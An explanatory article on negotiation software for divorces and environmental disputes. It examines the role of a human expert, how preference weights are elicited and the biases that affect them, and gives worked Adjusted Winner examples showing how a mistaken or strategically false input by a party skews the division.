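# Human Oversight of Negotiation Software: The Expert Between the System and the Parties

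## What negotiation software does and where the expert comes in

Negotiation software is any program that proposes, ranks or helps to produce terms of settlement between parties in dispute. The parties may be two spouses, a company and a regulator, or several governments. They enter what they own or what they want, and the program returns a figure, a list or a text that they can accept, change or reject. In the early 1980s, the Rand Corporation built the first such systems to use artificial intelligence, according to Lodder and Zeleznikow's *Artificial Intelligence and Online Dispute Resolution*. One helped legal experts settle product liability cases, but many later systems deal directly with the parties.

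One of these is amica, which Australia's legal aid commissions created for separating couples. amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property* shows a sample screen with invented figures. One partner would receive 45 per cent of the property ($450,000) and the other, Sam, 55 per cent ($550,000). A single line explains that the division is "based on how lawyers would handle a case like yours".

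Sam and the other partner can check the million dollars, because they listed the house, the car and the savings themselves, but they cannot check the 45. Canny, writing as the project's chief in *Can AI help resolve family law disputes?*, says the suggestion is based on the couple's assets and circumstances, the agreements that similar couples commonly reach, and the way courts generally handle such disputes. She does not give the formula that combines them. When amica launched in 2020, Gizmodo Australia complained that its website "barely describes" how the division works.

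The couple could take the 45 to someone who knows family law and ask whether it is sensible. That person would be the expert, a human specialist who works between the software and the parties as a mediator, facilitator or analyst. People who build negotiation software disagree about whether the parties need an expert, and some have changed their minds.

### The vocabulary of a settlement

In direct negotiation the parties deal with each other, alone or through lawyers, and nothing binds either of them until both agree. In mediation a neutral mediator helps them reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. An arbitrator is also neutral, but the parties have given the arbitrator the power to decide the dispute, and courts will generally enforce the decision. In *ODR and eNegotiation*, Thiessen, Miniato and Hiebert rank these methods by how much control the parties keep, with negotiation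 at the top, followed by mediation, arbitration, court and finally violence. Most negotiation software belongs near the top of that scale. For example, amica's 45 per cent does not bind anyone, and a couple who want a court to confirm their agreement must apply for an order.

A case in *Beyond Win-Win in Cyberspace* (Thiessen and McMahon, 2000), adapted from a teaching exercise, illustrates the other terms. A paper mill called Riverside discharges effluent into a river, and the state's environmental department wants it to install a scrubber. The two sides have seven points to settle, including the type of scrubber, the length of any plant closure and the size of a subsidy from the department. Each point is called an issue and has a stated range of possible outcomes. A package is a complete proposal that fixes an outcome for all seven issues.

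A weight measures how much a party cares about moving one issue from its worst to its best outcome, relative to the other issues. Riverside states its weights in thousands of dollars. The subsidy could range from nothing to $450,000, so its weight is 450. Riverside's engineers put the difference between the department's favourite scrubber and no scrubber at $300,000, so that issue has a weight of 300. The software uses such inputs to compute a satisfaction score for any package. By Riverside's scores, the department's opening proposal would cost the mill $758,000, and the mill's own $362,000.

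Riverside's fallback is what it can expect if the parties reach no agreement, which here means a court judgment. Negotiation textbooks call this a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Riverside has no reason to sign a package that scores worse than this fallback. A package is efficient if nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for another. Negotiators often stop short of efficiency without knowing it. In the Riverside case, the two sides reach a deal, and the software then finds a different package that scores almost ninety points higher for each.

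### Five kinds of software

The programs differ most in what they ask of the parties and what they give back.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind bidding | Each side's secret offers on a single sum | A settlement figure, or no deal | Both parties |
| Division and optimisation | Each side's weights or points | A package, or a list of who gets what | Usually both |
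| Court prediction | The facts of the case | The result a court would probably reach | Both, or one alone |
| Language models | What the parties write | Questions, reworded messages, suggested terms | Both, or one alone |
| Bargaining agents | One side's aims and limits | Offers and replies to the other side | One party |

Blind bidding is the simplest kind of negotiation software. Neither side sees what the other has offered, and the computer announces a deal once the offers come within a set range of each other. Cybersettle, a commercial service, started with insurance disputes, and Katsh reports in *ODR* that it went on to handle claims against New York City, including claims over potholes. An expert has little to add to the mechanism because the only issue is money, although a claimant may still want advice on what the claim is worth.

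When a dispute involves several issues, the software needs some measure of how much each party values each one. Adjusted Winner, a procedure for two parties, has each of them spread 100 points over the items in dispute and divides the items based on those points. Family_Winner, a program for Australian divorces, gives each item to the spouse who rates it higher and then adjusts the ratings of the remaining items. The solicitors and mediators who evaluated it were impressed by its trade-offs, but Lodder and Zeleznikow report that they had one major worry, which was that the program ignored justice. It worked from what the parents wanted, while Australian family law puts the needs of the children first.

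A later program, AssetDivider, tries to address that worry by also using an agreed dollar value for each item and the percentage of the whole that each spouse should receive. Mediators supply the percentage, so the remedy for what the first algorithm left out depends largely on them. The program awards an item to the spouse who rated it higher only if the award keeps that spouse within the percentage.

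Some software predicts what a court would decide, which tells the parties what to expect if negotiation fails. The developers of Split-Up, another Australian program, worked with family law specialists to identify 94 factors that bear on the division of property. They then used past judgments to train a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal settings until it reproduces the pattern in its examples. In a hypothetical case from Lodder and Zeleznikow, the husband gets 58 per cent of the property if the court accepts his account of the facts, but only 40 per cent if it also gives the wife custody of the children. A husband who is unlikely to win custody would therefore do well to settle for 40 per cent, and he could hardly have guessed the size of that drop without the program.

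Language models, AI systems trained on text to produce text, can edit what the parties say to each other. *Can AI make divorce less painful?* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, describes AI that rewrites one spouse's message to the other in neutral words. Head Topics' *On Good Terms Launches AI Platform to Streamline Divorce Process* relays the founders' account of how their South African platform uses AI at an earlier point. Each spouse separately enters information about finances, children and personal circumstances, and the platform sorts the matters on which they already agree from those still open. One founder is an attorney and mediator, and the platform offers human legal expertise alongside the AI.

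Bargaining agents negotiate for one side. Kraus and colleagues, whose work Lodder and Zeleznikow summarise, built one that bargained with human players in a simulated fishing crisis between Spain and Canada, with deadlines and the option of walking out. An older program, NEGOPLAN, only gave advice, but it too worked for one party. Its users applied it to industrial disputes in the Canadian paper industry. Such software is not neutral, and the other party has no reason to treat its offers as fair.

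A program can also serve one party or both, depending on who is using it. amica has a single-sided version, amica one, in which a person enters their own finances and an estimate of their former partner's (amica, 2023). Legal Aid Western Australia warns that the result is only an estimate, and that it becomes more accurate once both partners have supplied their information. Thiessen and colleagues developed Smartsettle, which builds on the approach of the software in the Riverside case. They propose that a hesitant party first use it privately, and even model the other side's preferences, before the two sides negotiate through it.

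### The expert's work

In their 2001 book on online dispute resolution, Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin called technology the "fourth party" (University of Haifa, *Prof. Ethan Katsh*, 2026), and the name stuck. The disputants are the first two parties, and the mediator or arbitrator is the third. The metaphor does not specify whether the third party remains involved. Wing, Martinez and colleagues, including Katsh, write in *Designing Ethical Online Dispute Resolution Systems* (2021) that technology shapes how people negotiate "with or without a third party".

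Where the third party does stay, the first task is to put the parties' values into the system. Thiessen and McMahon's facilitator first gets Riverside and the department to set aside their rival proposals and write one outline agreement with blanks. The facilitator helps them agree on a preliminary range for each blank, then works with each party separately on its private priorities. Some of this work is as simple as looking up an independent valuation, which the mediator does when a couple using AssetDivider cannot agree what the car is worth.

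The expert's second task is to interpret the software's output. A high score can result from a good package or a badly stated preference, and the score alone does not show which. Thiessen and colleagues tell negotiators to check whether each package's rating fits what they want. But a party can only compare the package with its own wishes. Solicitors and mediators noticed that Family_Winner made no provision for the children's needs because they knew what a family court would ask.

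The expert's third task is to work between the software and the parties. People rarely express their objections to a proposal as weights. They call the proposal an insult, or say they will never give up the house. The expert has to find out whether that means the house needs a higher weight, an issue is missing or a valuation is wrong, and then explain to both sides why the next proposal looks different. Lodder and Zeleznikow suggest that parties who dislike AssetDivider's answer should change their inputs, run it again, and consider whether they have failed to tell the system exactly what they want. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow alone in the middle of a divorce.

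All three tasks assume an expert who advises throughout, but some systems bring in a person only at the end. A family lawyer checks amica's suggestions for errors and bias. An official of the commission that runs the tool told Dudley-Nicholson, in *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce*, that if the suggested percentage is wrong, "we inform both of the parties within a couple of days". This check is a safeguard, but a much narrower one than advice throughout. If one partner forgot a savings account, or gave way on the value of the house to avoid a quarrel, the percentage may look ordinary to a lawyer who sees only the entries. The delay also suggests that a couple may receive the percentage before the lawyer has finished checking it.

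The phrase "human in the loop" describes an arrangement in which a person must act or approve before an output takes effect. It obscures this difference, and it can also obscure who the human is. Erica Mealy, a computer scientist whom Dudley-Nicholson interviewed, calls amica a decision support system because it informs "humans who go on to do something", and she counts that as human oversight. She also wants humans to check for bias. But the humans who act on amica's output are the couple, who cannot check the 45.

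### Does anyone need the expert?

Thiessen and McMahon wrote as early as 2000 that such systems are "best employed by a qualified neutral facilitator" who gives the parties orientation and guidance. They had One Accord in mind, and the article's author note lists Thiessen as president of One Accord Technologies, so he was describing a product he was selling. McMahon was a mediator and settlement counsel at a Denver law firm, so he had an interest in the use of facilitators.

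They may still be right, but the claim needs evidence from elsewhere because the article offers almost none. It reports average gains of sixteen per cent for each party in a Cornell study of a similarly complex case and credits those gains to negotiation support systems, but it does not compare parties who had a facilitator with parties who had only the software. Saying that the software is "best employed by" a facilitator is also weaker than saying that it is "useless without" one, since a facilitator might improve every settlement a little and still not be worth the fee.

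About a decade later, Thiessen took nearly the opposite view in a chapter written with colleagues. They look forward to software that "fully automates mediation", list the reduced use of experts among its advantages, and expect full automation in low-value disputes between two parties. They were selling a product too. But they also acknowledge that human mediators may become more necessary than before, since cheaper software would bring in more disputes and some would always need more help than a program can give.

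The argument for doing without the expert is mostly about access, because experts are expensive and scarce. Katsh recalls that a university pilot for eBay in 1999 handled two hundred disputes in two weeks, then by far the largest number anyone had handled online. By 2010 eBay put its figure at sixty million a year, or roughly 164,000 a day, which is far too many for human mediators to handle. In divorce the obstacle is price. University of Newcastle's *Using artificial intelligence to help sort out divorce* (2022) puts the cost of a complex Australian family case at more than A$200,000 for each party, while Canny gives amica's fees as A$165 to A$440 per couple, with a waiver for people on income support. The Mail & Guardian article adds that some South African spouses sign whatever they are offered because they can no longer afford to argue. Software without an expert may be much better for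 them than the alternative, which is no help at all, even if they cannot fully check what it suggests.

I think this argument is strong, but the price comparison flatters it.

The A$200,000 figure applies to complex cases, and a government official told a Senate inquiry, covered by Dudley-Nicholson, that amica is not meant for couples with complex finances or for cases of family violence. Canny likewise recommends it for couples on reasonably amicable terms, and says it guides people to specialist legal help when they need it. Most couples who can use the cheap tool would therefore never have faced the largest bills, and those who would have faced them still need a lawyer.

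## Turning a dispute into issues, ranges and weights

Before software can propose a settlement, people have to decide who is negotiating, which points are open, how far each point can move and how much each party cares about it. The software bases every later calculation on those answers, so an error in them can reach the final package unnoticed.

The paper mill case shows that people do much of this work. Thiessen and McMahon list many steps that a complex dispute requires before anyone enters a number. Someone has to identify the interest groups, appoint a facilitator, arrange the financing and choose representatives. The parties then agree on a process and learn the software and the legal and physical facts of the case.

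### Who counts as a party

A third group, besides the mill and the environmental department, appears briefly in the Riverside case. Riverside offers to close for two months to appease the department's "constituency", which presumably means people who live along the river or care about it. They have no weights of their own and affect the result only through what the department's negotiators enter on their behalf.

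Thiessen and McMahon's program, One Accord, gives every party equal influence by default when it divides the gains from a better package, although the parties can agree beforehand on other proportions. The existing parties have little reason to invite another, since that would mean more meetings and a smaller share of the gains. The expert therefore has to ask whom the settlement will affect and who could block it, since the finished package won't show whether anyone did.

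### From two proposals to one form

Thiessen and McMahon call the outline agreement with blanks a single negotiating form. It replaces two rival proposals, which differ on every point.

| Point | The department's proposal | Riverside's proposal | The blank in the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubber | Technoclean | Rotoblue | Technoclean, Rotoblue or none |
| Guarantee of the scrubber | Yes | No | Yes or no |
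| Subsidy | $10,000 | None | An amount |
| Liability insurance | $100,000 | $200,000 | An amount |
| Closure of the mill | None | Two months | A number of months |
| Publicity campaign | $50,000 | $100,000 | An amount |
| Compliance incentive | $100,000 | $150,000 | An amount |

Neither side gives anything up by accepting the form. As Thiessen and McMahon put it, each can say, "Just fill in the blanks with what I want." But besides deleting the numbers, the facilitator has added "no scrubber", an option in neither proposal, and separated the guarantee from the subsidy, which the department had offered together.

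It also gives the parties a reason to look again at the closure, because nobody asks what a month of closure costs while it is one line in a list of demands. The department originally wanted the mill shut for several months, and Riverside presents its two months as a painful concession, although its managers have privately decided that they could make good use of the down time. Deliberate bluffing of this kind is a separate problem from honest error, and the next section discusses it.

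Thiessen and McMahon want the list of issues to be comprehensive and free of redundancy. Both are difficult. The Riverside form, for instance, has a blank for the type of scrubber but none for the condition of the river. The type of scrubber is a proxy, an indirect measure of what the department presumably cares about. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*, review research on this problem and describe an experiment in which people choosing between pollution controls systematically gave too much weight to the level of emissions, the proxy, compared with the illness that the emissions caused. A department that has spent years promoting the Technoclean could easily do the same. An expert can ask how much cleaner the water would be with each machine, and may find that the parties need to consult an engineer before they set weights.

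Redundant issues lead to double counting. Riverside wants both a guarantee of the scrubber and liability insurance. If both would pay for some of the same losses when the scrubber fails, and Riverside gives each its full value, the score counts that protection twice. An expert can expose the overlap by asking Riverside what the insurance would still be worth once it has the guarantee. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues (2019) point out in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies* that there is no systematic method for building a concise list, so experts have to find such questions themselves.

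While the parties set a preliminary range for each blank, the facilitator tells them that this is not an opportunity to claim value. A range is not an offer. Riverside's worst package, with the worst outcome on every issue, is usually below its fallback, and Riverside would go to court before signing it. A party that does not understand this may refuse to list any outcome it dislikes, leaving the software few trades to propose. The parties can use constraints to exclude impossible combinations, such as a guarantee for a scrubber that nobody installs.

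### The additive score

Most software of this kind combines a party's answers by adding them up. For a package with n issues, the satisfaction score is

U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here w is the weight of an issue and v is the level that the package achieves on it, from 0 for the worst outcome in the range to 1 for the best. Riverside gives the subsidy a weight of 450 and the scrubber a weight of 300. Suppose one package contains the Technoclean and a subsidy of $225,000. This is Riverside's worst outcome on the scrubber and is halfway up the range on the subsidy, so the two issues contribute 300 × 0 + 450 × 0.5 = 225 points. In a second package, with no scrubber and no subsidy, they contribute 300 × 1 + 450 × 0 = 300 points. If everything else is the same, Riverside should prefer the second package by 75 points, or $75,000.

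The level need not rise in a straight line. One common way to find its shape is to ask for a midpoint. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) defines this as the outcome at which a party would give up as much of something else to get from the worst level to the midpoint as from the midpoint to the best. If the first two months of closure cost Riverside nothing, and every month after that cost the same amount, the midpoint of a range from zero to six months would be four months. A straight line would put it at three and exaggerate the cost of a short closure.

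Adding the parts together is correct only if the value of a change on one issue does not depend on the outcome of another. Riverside's issues do not meet this condition. It wants a guarantee for the Technoclean because it distrusts the new technology, it does not ask for one on the proven Rotoblue, and a guarantee is worthless if there is no scrubber. Thiessen and McMahon acknowledge that such links are common and say that One Accord can handle them, but they do not explain how. Kersten and Noronha (1997) write in *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* that INSPIRE, a negotiation system that went online in 1996, treats interactions between issues as insignificant. An expert who notices a strong link can merge the two issues into one, with options such as "Technoclean with guarantee" and "Technoclean without", and ask the party to score each option as a whole.

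The sum also assumes that a party will accept a loss on any issue if it gains enough on the others. This is reasonable for subsidies and publicity budgets, but some of the hardest disputes are about things people refuse to trade.

### Four ways to ask for weights

Adjusted Winner uses point allocation, in which each party spreads 100 points over the issues. Anyone can do this without training, which helps explain its appeal in tools for the public. But the method does not require the party to consider the range for each issue. Someone who gives 40 points to "closure" may be thinking of closure in general rather than the number of months in dispute.

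In swing weighting, the expert asks Riverside to imagine a package with the worst outcome on every issue and to choose the one issue it would most like to move to its best outcome. Of the two issues above, Riverside would choose the subsidy, so the expert gives that move 100 points. The expert then asks how much the move from a Technoclean to no scrubber is worth by comparison. The consistent answer is 67, because 300 is two thirds of 450.

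In pairwise comparison, a party considers two issues at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other. The best-known version, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, uses a scale from 1 to 9. Marttunen and colleagues note that it typically leaves out the ranges and that its weights are harder to interpret. The scale also limits the weight any one issue can receive to 75 per cent of the total with four issues, 60 per cent with Riverside's seven, and 50 per cent with ten. A mill that a long closure would bankrupt could not express how much more the length of the closure mattered to it than everything else.

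In an even swap, the party finds a change on one issue that exactly balances a change on another. Thiessen and McMahon trace the idea to a letter from Benjamin Franklin to Joseph Priestley, in which Franklin crossed out pros and cons of about equal importance until one side prevailed. In One Accord, the party creates hypothetical packages that it finds equally good, and the software adjusts the weights to match. Suppose Riverside compares having no scrubber and no subsidy with having a Technoclean scrubber and some subsidy. If it finds the two equally attractive when the subsidy reaches $300,000, the scrubber's weight must be 450 × (300/450), or 300.

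Even swaps are more demanding than handing out points, and they have their own bias. In the trade-off procedure that Sun and colleagues tested, which uses the same logic, a person starts from the worst level of one issue and raises it until two alternatives seem equal. People tend to stop too close to where they began. If Riverside started from a subsidy of zero and stopped at $240,000 when its true figure was $300,000, the scrubber's weight would fall from 300 to 240. Sun and colleagues gave 336 people a choice of apartments with three attributes and varied which attribute they valued the others against. The weights changed significantly depending on that attribute, which in practice the analyst chooses.

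### Why a weight depends on its range

A firm might have only two issues to settle, a closure of up to six months and a payment to the firm of up to $100,000. Suppose it gives a weight of 60 to avoiding the full closure and 40 to receiving the full payment. Avoiding six months of closure is then worth one and a half times as much to the firm as $100,000, or $150,000. If value is linear, each month of closure costs the firm $25,000.

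Now the other side concedes that the closure will last one month at most. The closure issue is worth $25,000 from worst to best, and the payment is still worth $100,000, so the weights should become 20 and 80. If someone enters the new range but keeps the weights at 60 and 40, the software will value one month of closure at $150,000, six times the correct figure. It will score a package with no closure and no payment at 60, and a package with a month's closure and the full $100,000 at 40, even though the second package would leave the firm $75,000 better off.

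A weight applies to a particular move on a particular range, and the firm did not specify a move when it said that closures matter more than money. Nothing it said has become false, and it may still believe it.

Critics of importance ratings had argued that they ignore the range of the alternatives. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) tested this in two experiments in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* and found negligible adjustment, as Monat (2009) reports in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. The result has held up fairly well. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) tested two methods and found that people changed their weights by less than theory requires with both. Their index of range sensitivity is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for perfect adjustment,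 and Monat gives their average as 0.34.

How the expert asks about weights makes a large difference. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the range sensitivity index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-offs. Questions that mention the range get better answers, but none of the methods reached 1.

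Monat's example of a car buyer suggests that an index of 0.62, which reflects swing weighting's typical error, can lead to a poor choice. The buyer gives price 70 per cent of the weight and divides the rest equally among fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive is the best on everything except price. When each range is stretched to a scale from 0 to 10 and the weights stay the same, the cheapest car wins with 7 points against 3 for the most expensive. (Monat prints 0.3, but his table adds up to 3.) With ideal weights, price falls to about 18 per cent and the most expensive car wins easily. With the weights Monat gives for an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by about 5.1 points to 4.9, so the buyer would give up a much better car to save $200.

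Experts disagree about the remedy. Fischer preferred trade-offs and swing weighting because they came closest to the correct adjustment. Monat thinks that people do not naturally think in terms of the range being negotiated. He would let them keep their general sense of importance and stretch the scale to run from the worst to the best outcome they can realistically imagine. He is defending his own proposal, and a scale based on imagination may be hard to define. But part of his advice suits negotiation well, because ranges keep shrinking as parties make concessions. If the expert leaves the original six-month range in the software, avoiding one month scores only a sixth of 60, or 10 points, against 40 for the payment, and the weights remain correct. The expert has to ask for weights again only if someone resets the scale.

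Riverside avoids most of this trouble by stating its weights in dollars. If the maximum subsidy fell from $450,000 to $225,000, the weight would fall from 450 to 225, and no one would have to reassess the subsidy's importance. Parties therefore have good reason to use money as the unit wherever they honestly can.

### How the list of issues changes the weights

Dividing one issue into several tends to raise its total weight. Researchers call this the splitting bias. Marttunen and colleagues found it in all five of the relevant experiments they reviewed, even when researchers had told participants to avoid it. The Riverside form is at risk because four of its seven issues (subsidy, insurance, publicity and incentive) are sums that the department would pay, while the cleanliness of the river depends mainly on one. If the department's negotiators spread 100 points over the seven issues, they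 may give money more weight than they would have given it as a single issue.

The expert can group the four payments and ask for a weight for the whole group first. But grouping also introduces a bias, because people avoid giving very high or very low weights to the main groups. An issue that is alone in its group therefore receives more weight than one that shares its group with several others.

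Most of these experiments used students and hypothetical choices, so Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in the lists and weights from 61 real environmental and energy decisions. The structure of the list seemed to influence the weights substantially, but they found no evidence that people give every issue about the same weight. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, treat that tendency as one of the main biases and study it experimentally. Part of the apparent evidence for it may come from averaging. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages over large groups move towards equal weights even if the individuals do not weight issues equally. An expert who sees seven weights of about 14 cannot tell from the numbers whether the party cares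 equally about all seven issues or has stopped thinking about the question.

Studies of people who are actually bargaining are rarer. In online negotiations through INSPIRE, Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2018) found that negotiators relied on mental shortcuts when they built the scoring systems meant to represent their preferences. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim by Thiessen and colleagues that optimisation uses "detailed and highly accurate information from all parties". The information may be detailed, but a party can supply a weight to the nearest thousand dollars without thinking carefully about it.

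### Values that resist scoring

Suppose a community is negotiating with a developer over land that contains a burial ground, and the community says no payment could make it give up the graves. An analyst might try to represent this with an enormous weight, say 1,000 for the burial ground and 100 for all other issues together. Any package that protects the graves then gives the community more than 90 per cent of its possible score. If the software is designed to satisfy both sides equally, it may award nearly everything else to the developer to balance that high score. The community would then lose on most other issues in exchange for keeping graves it never considered negotiable.

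A constraint represents the refusal better. The expert removes every package that disturbs the graves, and the parties negotiate over the rest. This also fits the theory behind the weights. Sun and colleagues say the trade-off procedure works within a compensatory range, which is the set of outcomes over which a person will accept a loss on one issue for a gain on another. An absolute refusal marks the limit of that range.

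Every constraint removes possible agreements, and enough of them may leave two parties with nothing to negotiate, so the expert has to find out how far each refusal extends. Safety is a common example. A department may rightly refuse any discharge above a legal limit, whatever the subsidy, and still be willing to trade money against further reductions below it. If it says "We will not compromise on safety", the expert has to ask whether it means only the limit or every further reduction as well. With the burial ground, even asking for a price may cause offence, so it is better to ask which uses of the land would be acceptable.

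An apology causes a different difficulty. The form can list it as a yes-or-no issue, but its value depends on the wording, who gives it, whether the recipient believes it, and possibly the rest of the package. An apology from a hospital that pays full compensation may mean a great deal to a patient, while the same words in exchange for a lower payment may look like a way to save money. The additive score cannot represent this because it gives the apology the same points in both packages. The expert may do better to negotiate the text separately. A party that gets a sincere apology may then accept a package with a modest score, and someone will have to explain why to the other side.

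Children's interests, which Family_Winner left out, are even harder to represent. Better elicitation cannot add them, because the weights record the parents' priorities. Someone has to bring in the child's needs separately, either by limiting which packages are acceptable or by having another person speak for the child.

Moral labels can also distort the weights of issues that parents are willing to trade. Marttunen and colleagues report some evidence that people give environmental and social objectives more weight than economic ones, especially when the consequences are unclear, perhaps because these objectives seem more ethical. A father may give "the children's welfare" 90 points when the actual disagreement is over which parent has them on alternate Thursdays. This resembles the range error, but he might not accept that it is an error. According to Monat, Beattie and Baron found weights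 that stayed the same regardless of range in five of six experiments, and speculated that the reason was partly moral. The father may be stating a principle, which an expert should record, but only the value he places on a Thursday should go into the formula.

### The expert's influence on the answers

All of this assumes that the party already has preferences for the expert to record. Sun and colleagues cite behavioural research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. This is plausible for a mill manager who has never compared a publicity campaign with a month's closure.

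The expert therefore has some influence on the weights, and much of it is useful. If the expert tells Riverside what a Technoclean costs to run, or shows that two of its answers contradict each other, Riverside may change its mind for good reasons. The influence is harder to defend when the weights change because of something uninformative, such as the order of the questions or the starting figure for an adjustment. *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) reports an experiment in which different sequences of swaps led to systematically different results. The influence can also start earlier. *Path dependence in Operational Research* (Hämäläinen and Lahtinen, 2016) includes the choice of team, the framing of the problem and the choice of model among the steps that can affect an outcome.

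Displaying scores may also influence people. INSPIRE shows users a graph of the offers, rated on their own scale. Kersten and Noronha noticed that some users kept revising their preferences during the negotiation, apparently to get a graph with high final scores. Preferences can change for better reasons as a dispute goes on, but these users seem to have been raising their scores without improving the deal. INSPIRE does not allow revisions after the parties reach a first agreement, because a change then could alter which packages count as improvements.

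The simplest safeguard is to show the range every time the party gives a weight, which reduces the range error without removing it. Warnings and training are less reliable, as the persistence of the splitting bias shows. Sun and colleagues conclude from earlier work that changing the structure of the task has reduced anchoring more consistently. In their experiment, the distortion shrank when people weighted the other attributes against both the most and the least important attribute. An expert working with Riverside could use both comparisons and ask the mill to reconsider wherever the two sets of answers conflict.

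Another check is to ask about whole packages. After INSPIRE's users rate the issues and their options, they rate several complete packages, and the program uses a regression to find the weights that best fit those ratings. One Accord can generate a package that should be as good for a party as one the party has already seen. If Riverside clearly prefers one of the two, its weights are wrong or an issue is missing.

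An expert can also admit that the party does not know its exact weights. Mustajoki and Hämäläinen (2005), in *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier*, support even swaps with a model that accepts incomplete information about preferences. Riverside might be sure only that the scrubber is worth between $250,000 and $350,000. The slides *System debiasing* list other options, including averaging several responses, correcting them for the estimated bias, and choosing a sequence of questions in which the biases cancel out. But a correction requires a reliable estimate, and one from students choosing apartments may not apply to a company facing a lawsuit.

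Asking both parties the same questions does not solve the problem. Suppose the facilitator uses the subsidy as the reference issue with both Riverside and the department, and both give it too much weight as a result. The software will treat the subsidy as the main point of conflict and may overlook a package that is better for both parties, in which one side gives way on money in return for something it values more.

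This influence would remain even without the expert. Thiessen and colleagues suggest automated setup assistants that take users through the initial input in defined steps. Someone still has to choose the order of those steps and their starting figures, which are then the same for every user. Researchers could at least test a fixed script on hundreds of people, which is hard to do with one mediator's habits. But a good mediator would ask the father about the Thursdays if he gave 90 points to his children's welfare, while a fixed script will accept the number and move on.

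## How the software reaches a recommendation, and what a wrong input does to it

Once the parties have entered their numbers, the software can produce a settlement without further input. Adjusted Winner is the easiest of these programs to follow by hand, so it is a good example for tracing the effect of a mistake. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published the procedure in 1996, and NYU's *Adjusted Winner*, a website that draws on their books, sets out the steps.

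### One division, worked through

Ana and Ben, an invented couple, are divorcing and have four things to divide. Each distributes 100 points among the four without seeing the other's numbers.

| Item | Ana's points | Ben's points | Ana's points divided by Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 50 | 30 | 1.67 |
| Pension | 20 | 45 | 0.44 |
| Savings | 20 | 15 | 1.33 |
| Car | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

Each item first goes to the person who gave it more points. Ana gets the house and the savings, worth 70 points to her, and Ben gets the pension, worth 45 to him. Both gave the car the same number of points, so it goes to Ben, who is behind, and brings his total to 55.

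Ana is now 15 points ahead and has to give something back. Adjusted Winner starts with whichever of her items has the lowest ratio in the last column, which is the savings. Every point Ben gains from the savings costs Ana 1.33 points, while a point from the house would cost her 1.67. If p is the fraction of the savings that moves to Ben, the scores are equal when

70 − 20p = 55 + 15p

This makes p equal to 15/35, or 3/7. Ana gets the house and 4/7 of the savings, and Ben gets the pension, the car and the other 3/7. Her score is 50 + 20 × 4/7 = 61.43, and his is 45 + 10 + 15 × 3/7, which is also 61.43.

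The scores are equal and the package is efficient. It is therefore also envy-free, meaning that neither party would rather have the other's share. If both scores were below 50, Ana and Ben could swap shares and both end up above 50, so the package would not be efficient. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) proves that no other procedure that splits at most one item always gives equal scores and an efficient package.

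The couple cannot know in advance which item they will have to split. Savings are easy to divide, but if the item had been the house, they would have had to sell it or agree on a payment. NYU suggests that a mediator could tell the couple how the item divides, say four sevenths to three sevenths, but not who gets the larger part. Both then have a reason to agree on fair terms.

### When Ana misunderstands the pension

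Suppose Ana gave the pension only 20 points because she looked at its current balance and did not realise it would pay an income for life. If someone had explained this, she would have entered 35 for the house, 40 for the pension, 15 for the savings and 10 for the car.

The house and 4/7 of the savings are worth 35 + 15 × 4/7 = 43.57 to her by those informed points. Ben's share is worth 56.43 to her, so she would rather have his. The screen still shows 61.43 for each of them, because the program has only the numbers she entered.

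With the correct points, Ana wins the house, Ben wins the pension, and they tie on the savings and the car. One division that equalises their scores, at 52.5 each, gives Ana the house, the car and half the savings, and Ben the pension and the other half. Because of her mistake, Ana lost the car and gained only an extra fourteenth of the savings. This left her 8.93 points worse off and Ben 8.93 points better off, although he did nothing wrong.

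The mistake also made the settlement look better. Scores rise when two people want different things, because each can give up what matters less to them. Ana and Ben appeared to value the pension differently, and the program used that difference to give each of them a score of 61.43. In fact they both wanted it, and the best equal score available was 52.5. An expert who compared the two results only by score would choose the wrong one.

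### When Ana lies

In another case, Ana's original points are right, but she has found out what Ben will enter and instead reports 31 for the house, 43 for the pension, 16 for the savings and 10 for the car.

Ana still wins the house and the savings, by one point each, but they now appear to be worth only 47 to her. Ben gets the pension, worth 45 to him, and the tied car, which brings him to 55. This time Ben is ahead, so he has to give Ana part of the item with the lowest ratio of his points to hers, which is the car. Moving 40 per cent of it to Ana leaves both on 51. By their real points, Ben has 51 and Ana has 50 + 20 + 4 = 74, compared with the 61.43 she would have had if she had been honest.

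NYU gives a similar example with two paintings. Carol values a Matisse at 75 points and a Picasso at 25, and Bob values them the other way round. If both report honestly, each gets their favourite and 75 points. If Carol knows Bob's points and reports only 26 for the Matisse, she still wins it, and the program gives her a third of the Picasso to make up for what looks like a poor share. She ends up with about 83 points and Bob with 50.

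As Aziz and colleagues point out, the package Adjusted Winner produces is always envy-free by the points the parties report. Anyone who reports their true points therefore gets at least half, which is 50 in both examples, whatever the other person does. This guarantee does not cover people who are wrong about what they own. Ana's misunderstanding left her with 43.57, a worse result than Ben could have caused by lying.

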